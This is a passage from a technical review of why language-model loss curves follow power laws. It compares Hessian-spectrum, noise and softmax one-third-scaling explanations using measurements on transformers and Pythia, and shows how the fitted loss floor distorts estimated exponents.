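If every feature starts with a similar q_0, feature p takes a time proportional to 1/a_p, or p^b. By time t, the network has learned about t^(1/b) features. The loss that remains comes from the others:

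L(t) ∝ Σ p^(−2b) (over p > t^(1/b)) ∝ t^(−(2b−1)/b)

This exponent is (β − 1)/α again, with b in place of α and 2b in place of β, but b now describes how long it takes to learn each feature instead of how fast the curvatures fall with rank. For b = 0.8, the loss exponent is 0.75. The first two features are learned at times 1 and 1.74 in suitable units, so the early loss curve has visible steps. Features 100 and 101 are learned at times 39.8 and 40.1, so the drops in loss they produce merge into a smooth curve.

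The difficult part is to show that the features don't interfere with one another. Ren and colleagues prove this for small initial weights, small steps and a number of features that grows slowly enough with the input dimension. Once a unit has learned its feature, that feature no longer contributes to the error, so the other units move towards different ones. A network with m units learns about m features, up to logarithmic factors, which leaves a loss floor proportional to m^(−(2b−1)).

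They checked the result with 1,024 features in 2,048 dimensions and b = 0.8, using gradient descent on the exact expected loss. The theory predicts that, with the best model size at each compute budget, the loss falls as compute to the power −1/3. The simulated slope was slightly steeper, which they attribute to the finite number of features.

No fixed Hessian can reproduce these drops. Near the start, the loss has almost no slope or curvature towards a feature that the network will later learn, and the useful curvature appears only as the unit turns towards that feature. The theory still needs a power law, now in the importance of the features, and it does not explain why the features of real data would follow one.

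The input spectrum can also affect how long the network has to search. Ricci and colleagues prove that when inputs have equal variance in all directions, a single unit needs more than about N³ examples to detect a certain signal in the phases of N-pixel inputs. With a power-law spectrum, the number can be nearly proportional to N, even though both classes have the same spectrum, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

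The loss exponent alone may not be enough to tell whether the kernel is fixed or features are learned suddenly. When Ren and colleagues tune the step size to the length of the run, the final loss falls with the number of examples as n^(−(2b−1)/(2b)), an exponent that also appears in theories of linear models. The two mechanisms differ more clearly in the loss on individual features. Under a fixed kernel, a mode whose loss decays as exp(−t/T) has 39% less loss by T/2 than at the start, while the loss on a feature learned suddenly at T has barely fallen by then.

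## Does the spectrum explain the loss curve of a language model?

Meterez and colleagues measured the eigenvalues and the distribution of the excess loss over the modes for the same language model. The tail eigenvalues follow a power law, but the source exponent β is below 1, so the formula ξ = (β − 1)/α does not apply. They attribute the shape of the loss curve to noise instead. In a rival account, the power-law loss comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, and the spectrum does not have to follow a power law.

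### How far ahead does a quadratic predict the loss?

The model is a transformer with 150 million parameters, or 168 million counting its embedding layers, and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Meterez and colleagues trained it with Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text, in batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. Each sequence has 1,024 tokens, so the runs took roughly 3 million, 46,000 and 2,900 steps. The learning rate rose during the first 10% of training and then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak.

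They saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint, they trained for another 10% on a simplified loss, keeping the optimiser state and the schedule, and then evaluated the resulting parameters on the real network. The linearised version expands only the network, while the quadratic version also expands the cross-entropy loss to second order. The table shows how long the predicted fall in the loss stayed within 10% of the real fall, as a percentage of all training tokens. The maximum is 10, because each run covers 10% of training.

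| Starting checkpoint | Linearised, batch size 1 | Quadratic, batch size 1 | Linearised, batch size 1,024 | Quadratic, batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Both approximations fail almost immediately early in training but work well near the end. The learning-rate schedule probably explains part of the improvement. The last 10% of the tokens account for only about 2% of the run's intrinsic time (the sum of the step sizes), compared with 17% for the window that starts at the 20% checkpoint. A local approximation is more accurate when the parameters move less. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the parameters, the predictions were poor even late in training.

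The late agreement also doesn't mean that one quadratic describes the whole run. Each checkpoint has its own gradient and curvature, and the test doesn't predict how they change between checkpoints.

### The head and the tail of the spectrum

Meterez and colleagues measured the spectra of the Gauss-Newton matrix and the full Hessian down to about the ten-millionth eigenvalue. They measured each matrix in its raw form and after rescaling by Adam's step size for each parameter. The rescaled form is the relevant one for training with Adam.

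At batch sizes 1 and 64, the rescaled spectrum splits into a head and a tail near rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. The head's eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer, which computes a score for every token. Image classifiers have about one outlier eigenvalue per class, and every token is a class for a language model. At a batch size of 1,024, the split disappears. Meterez and colleagues suggest that the unembedding layer's eigenvectors line up with individual parameters, so Adam can rescale them separately. Large-batch Adam can then cancel the differences in curvature completely, while small-batch Adam divides only by the square root of the curvature.

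The tail's eigenvectors are spread over all layer types, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each. Between ranks 10^5 and 10^7, the Gauss-Newton spectra at all three batch sizes, with or without Adam's rescaling, differ only by a constant factor. The spectra change little between the middle and the end of training.

The tail's capacity exponent is about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian, so from rank 10^5 to 10^7 their eigenvalues fall by factors of about 80 and 20, respectively. The remainder R clearly matters in the tail, and it also produces the Hessian's negative eigenvalues. At a batch size of 1,024, the largest negative eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian are much larger in magnitude than the positive ones. Their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the layers that feed the network's hidden neurons. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause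 is neurons that are almost never active. Adam's estimate of these neurons' typical gradient falls nearly to zero, and dividing by it makes the rescaled curvature very large.

### A source exponent below 1

At the end of training, the Gauss-Newton matrix had a source exponent β between 0.1 and 0.2 in the part of the tail that the method could resolve. For the Hessian, β was between 0.3 and 0.6.

With values this low, most of the excess loss would lie in modes with eigenvalues too small to measure. The ten million measurable modes are only 6% of the spectrum, and if β = 0.15 held for every mode, they would contain about 9% of the excess loss.

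With β < 1, the bias has no power-law phase and decays exponentially after about p^α steps, so Meterez and colleagues expect noise to determine the loss curve. In a problem with finitely many modes, averaging the parameters over T steps eventually makes the noise term fall as 1/T. To check this, they fitted

L = L* + A·T^(−γ)

to the loss against the number of training tokens T, for all their runs with tuned learning rates. The runs shared one floor, which came out at L* ≈ 2.502. In nearly every run γ was close to 1, which agrees with the prediction for noise.

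### Do the runs last long enough for this explanation?

The source exponent in the theory describes the error at the start, but Meterez and colleagues measured it after training had already reduced the error in the steep modes. This can make the exponent much smaller. Suppose λ_i = 1/i, the starting excess loss in mode i is i^(−1.5), and η = 1. After t steps, the remaining excess loss is

i^(−1.5)·exp(−2t/i)

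and its slope on log-log axes corresponds to a local source exponent of 1.5 − 2t/i. At rank 10t this is 1.3, but at rank 2t it is only 0.5. A measurement near the boundary between learned and unlearned modes would give β < 1, although the problem started with β = 1.5 and its loss falls as a power law.

Noise also changes the distribution. At a constant step size, noise gives β = α in the learned modes, or about 1 here. Averaging the parameters lowers β to 0, and reducing the step size also flattens the distribution. An exponent of 0.1 to 0.2 could therefore describe leftover noise rather than the initial error.

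The number of steps is another problem. A rough calculation assumes that the Gauss-Newton power law holds from the first rank to the last and that the step size is always 1/λ_1. For 168 million parameters and α = 0.96, p^α is about 8 × 10^7 steps. The right-hand column shows how much of the starting excess loss full-batch gradient descent would remove in each run if β were 0.15 from the start.

| Batch size | Steps | p^α divided by steps | Excess loss removed |
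|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 27 | 25% |
| 64 | 46,000 | 1,700 | 1% |
| 1,024 | 2,900 | 28,000 | 0.1% |

All three runs would end long before the exponential phase. The real runs removed far more of the loss than the quadratic predicts with β = 0.15. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 8,192, or about 9.0, and training brought the loss most of the way down to the fitted floor of 2.5. The starting error therefore can't have been spread over this spectrum with β = 0.15. Either more of it was in the steep modes, or early changes in the network, which the quadratic doesn't capture, caused much of the drop in loss.

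The 1/T law for noise has the same difficulty. After averaging, the noise is proportional to k/T, where k is the number of modes learned so far. During the first p^α steps, k grows as T^(1/α), so for α near 1 the ratio k/T hardly changes. The ratio falls as 1/T only once nearly every mode has been learned.

This calculation shows that β < 1 is insufficient evidence for a noise-dominated loss. The argument for noise also requires the runs to outlast the slowest important modes, and the measured spectra don't extend to those modes. But the calculation doesn't rule out noise as the cause, because the critical time is very uncertain. With the Hessian's exponent of 0.65, p^α is only about 220,000 steps, and of the three runs, only the one with a batch size of 1 lasted longer than that. A head that rises above the tail's power law lengthens the critical time, and a flatter head shortens it. The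 step size also changed during training.

An exponent near 1 can also have causes other than noise. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* finds one in a model that has to store 1,024 features in fewer dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. With feature frequencies proportional to i^(−1.1) and equally important features, a model with enough dimensions has a loss exponent of about 0.09. In the compressed model, the exponent in the middle of training was about 1, and it stayed there when the features' frequencies or importance changed. Interference makes the model learn all features in parallel instead of one after another. The result is empirical, and it required a ReLU and a trainable bias at the output.

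### Stability at small and large batch sizes

Meterez and colleagues found more direct evidence of noise by testing how close the runs were to instability. They built a quadratic at each checkpoint, froze Adam's rescaling, and trained on the quadratic with the learning rate and batch size each multiplied by factors between ¼ and 4. They ran each setting with ten random data orderings and counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100. They also removed the 1% of sequences with the largest curvature, because a single rare token could otherwise make almost any setting diverge.

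At batch sizes 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and divergent runs fell at a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size, so noise set the limit. At 1,024, the limit applied to the learning rate alone, as in full-batch training. Most of training took place within a factor of two of the boundary, and halving the learning rate always made training stable.

The stability boundary depends on what "stable" means. For example, if each step on a single parameter θ uses either the loss ½θ² or the loss (3/2)θ² with equal probability, and the learning rate η is 1, then the step multiplies θ by 0 or −2. After t steps, θ is zero except with probability 2^(−t), in which case θ² has grown by a factor of 4^t. The average of θ² therefore doubles at every step, although almost every run converges. Some of the language-model settings were stable but became unstable when the learning rate and batch size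 were both halved. This can't happen if stability means a finite average square, so rare large jumps may matter in these runs too.

These tests show that noise limits the learning rate at small batch sizes. They don't measure how much of the excess loss comes from noise, or how that part falls during training.

### How softmax can produce an exponent of 1/3

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, explain the loss curve without a power-law spectrum. In their model, a fixed "teacher" multiplies random inputs by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of 128 classes, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

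q_i = exp(y_i) / Σ exp(y_j) (over j)

A "student" with the same form learns to match these probabilities. The important quantity is the scale s of the logits, meaning their standard deviation. When s is small, the classes have similar probabilities. When s is large, nearly all the probability is on one class, and the distribution is peaked. (The paper writes β for s.)

Suppose that the teacher's scale is very large and that the student already ranks the classes correctly, so it only has to increase its own scale. The loss then falls as a power law for the following reasons:

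1. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits after dividing them by s. The student's loss on an input is about ln(1 + exp(−sg)), which is small unless g is less than about 1/s. Only near-ties between two classes still contribute.
2. If the density of gaps near zero is a positive number ρ, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/s. Integrating over g gives L ≈ ρπ²/(12s).
3. The slope of the loss is proportional to 1/s², so under gradient descent ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², where τ is intrinsic time.
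4. This gives s ∝ τ^(1/3), and therefore L ∝ τ^(−1/3).

A tenfold lower loss requires a tenfold larger scale and 1,000 times as much training. A single direction can produce the power law here, unlike on a fixed quadratic, because its curvature keeps falling. The second derivative of 1/s is 2/s³, and s³ is proportional to τ, so the curvature is proportional to 1/τ.

The law holds while s is above about √(2 ln n), where n is the number of classes, and far below the teacher's scale. Near-ties must also be common enough. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "dog" and "cat" may be equally likely to follow "my favorite pet is a".

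Numerical calculations with 128 classes gave a loss proportional to s^(−1.15) and a gradient proportional to s^(−2.26), instead of the limiting powers −1 and −2. These values imply a loss exponent of 1.15/3.26, or 0.35. In training with the best learning rate, the loss followed the one-third law and the scale grew with exponent 0.38. For teachers with a small scale, the loss fell much faster, roughly exponentially.

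Liu and colleagues compared the two explanations directly. When they gave the inputs of a softmax model a power-law covariance, the loss exponent stayed at 1/3. They then removed softmax and trained the resulting linear model on the squared error between logits. Without a power law in the inputs, its loss decayed exponentially. With α = 2, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1/2, the value of 1 − 1/α. The spectrum therefore determined the exponent in the linear model but not in the softmax model.

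In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) derive the same law with mini-batch noise and without assuming that the student is already aligned with the teacher. In their model, each label is the teacher's top class. At a constant learning rate, both the loss and the error rate fall as t^(−1/3), but only the error-rate result depends on noise. If the learning rate decays as t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the loss exponent drops to (1 − γ)/3 and the error-rate exponent rises to (2 + γ)/6.

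They also show that a power law in the data can hide the one-third law. If a problem consists of separate tasks with frequencies proportional to k^(−ν), the total error falls as a power of t, with an exponent of 1/3 or 1 − 1/ν, whichever is smaller. For ν = 1.2, the smaller exponent is 1 − 1/ν = 1/6, so the rare tasks determine the curve even though the error on each task falls as t^(−1/3). The two explanations can therefore apply to the same model. In experiments with correlated inputs, a steeper covariance spectrum delayed the one-third law but didn't change the exponent late in training.

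### The evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues tested the law on Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. They evaluated models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at 13 points in training, and fitted each model's loss as a power of intrinsic time plus a constant floor, also fitted. *Neural Scaling Universality*, a later position paper by Liu and Gore (2026), gives the four fitted exponents as between 0.31 and 0.37. With each model's floor subtracted, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided. A single line explained 98% of the variance when the loss was plotted against intrinsic time, and 93% against steps. The newer OLMo-2 models gave similar exponents.

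Next-token distributions also seem peaked enough for the theory to apply. A study of DeepMind's Chinchilla models estimated that the uncertainty inherent in text is at most 1.69 nats per token. For independent Gaussian logits over 32,000 tokens, an uncertainty of 1.69 nats corresponds to a scale of about 6.9, which is above the threshold of 4.6 that the theory requires.

The agreement is good, but each fit has three free parameters and only about eleven points, all from one run. The evaluation text also comes from a different collection than the training text. More seriously, the logit scale in Pythia grew with an exponent near 1/3 only at first. It then stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate, so step 4 of the derivation can't explain the later part of the curve. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weights were still rotating into the right directions. They saw similar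 behaviour in the toy model with weight decay, but have no derivation for it.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) offers a different explanation. A transformer also uses softmax in its attention heads, to set the weight of each earlier token. In toy models, a softmax anywhere in the network can slow the whole network to the one-third law if it has to learn a peaked distribution. In Pythia-12B, the logits of some attention heads kept growing with exponents near 1/3 late in training, while those of the output layer did not.

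They then trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to copy the logits of a trained model of the same size, using squared error, which removes softmax from the output. The output logits soon stopped growing, but some attention logits kept growing, and the tail of the loss still followed a one-third law. The output softmax therefore can't be the only cause of that law. The experiment is weaker evidence that attention is the cause, because with squared error a power-law spectrum could also produce a power-law loss. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues would have to measure α and β for the same run.

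### How can fits give both 1/3 and 1?

A fitted exponent depends strongly on the loss floor. If the true excess loss x falls with exponent ξ, and the assumed floor is too high by an amount d, the slope on log-log axes gives an apparent exponent of

ξ·x/(x − d)

When d = 2x/3, a true exponent of 1/3 appears as 1. Suppose the loss is exactly 2.2 + 0.45·t^(−1/3), where t is the fraction of the run completed. The table shows the apparent exponent at three points in the run for different assumed floors.

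| Fraction of run | Loss | Floor 0 | Floor 2.2 (true) | Floor 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 2.87 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 2.65 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Published exponents also vary with the floor. Liu and colleagues point out that Kaplan and colleagues (2020) assumed no floor and found an exponent of 0.095 for dataset size. The Chinchilla study fitted a floor and found 0.28, and a later analysis of its data gave 0.37. When Volkova and colleagues fitted curves for five optimisers separately, the exponent again varied with the fitted floor.

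Fitting the floor helps only if the data cover a wide enough range. In the example, the curve 2.555 + 0.095/t stays within about 0.02 of the true loss over the last 70% of the run, even though its exponent is 1 and its floor is 0.35 too high. At 10% of the run, the curve is 0.34 above the true loss. Excluding early checkpoints is reasonable if training starts in a different regime, but those checkpoints are also the most useful for estimating the floor.

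The two sets of fits cover token ranges that hardly overlap. The Pythia fits run from about 1 billion to 300 billion tokens, whereas Meterez and colleagues' runs end at 3 billion. Liu and Gore expect the exponent to change over training. They note that a theory based on the statistics of language predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which agrees with early training, before the distributions become peaked. But the change they expect makes the loss curve steeper later in training, so it can't explain why the shorter runs have the larger exponent.

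The fitted exponent also depends on the choice of time variable. Meterez and colleagues fit the loss against tokens, and Liu and colleagues fit it against intrinsic time. The two variables are proportional across completed runs with the same schedule shape, peak learning rate and batch size, but not within a single cosine run. Over the second half of Meterez and colleagues' schedule, the number of tokens doubles but intrinsic time grows by only 37%. A loss that depends only on intrinsic time would therefore flatten when plotted against tokens. But smaller steps also remove noise, which makes the measured loss drop faster. The fitted exponent can be too low or too high, depending on which effect is larger.

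### A measurement that would separate the accounts

Researchers could remove the uncertainty about the floor by training a new model to reproduce the full next-token probabilities of a trained model with the same architecture. The lowest possible mismatch would then be zero, so they could read the exponent directly from the curve. A second new model could learn from single tokens sampled from the same probabilities, which would keep the target the same on average but add label noise. Both new models would need a constant learning rate and the same parameter averaging.

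If noise causes the exponent near 1, the model trained on full probabilities should have a clearly different loss curve, because its noise fades as its predictions approach those probabilities. If softmax is the cause, both curves should approach the one-third law, and the attention logits should grow as τ^(1/3). If a fixed spectrum is the cause, α and β measured at an early checkpoint should predict the rest of the loss curve, including its exponent.

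Another test would be to measure curvature repeatedly during training along the direction in which the attention logits grow. This curvature is constant on a fixed quadratic but falls as 1/τ in the softmax model. The existing spectra can't distinguish the two because a curvature proportional to 1/τ would fall by only about 27% between the middle and the end of Meterez and colleagues' runs, which is hard to see on a plot that covers six orders of magnitude. At a constant learning rate, it would fall about 100-fold between 1% and 100% of training.
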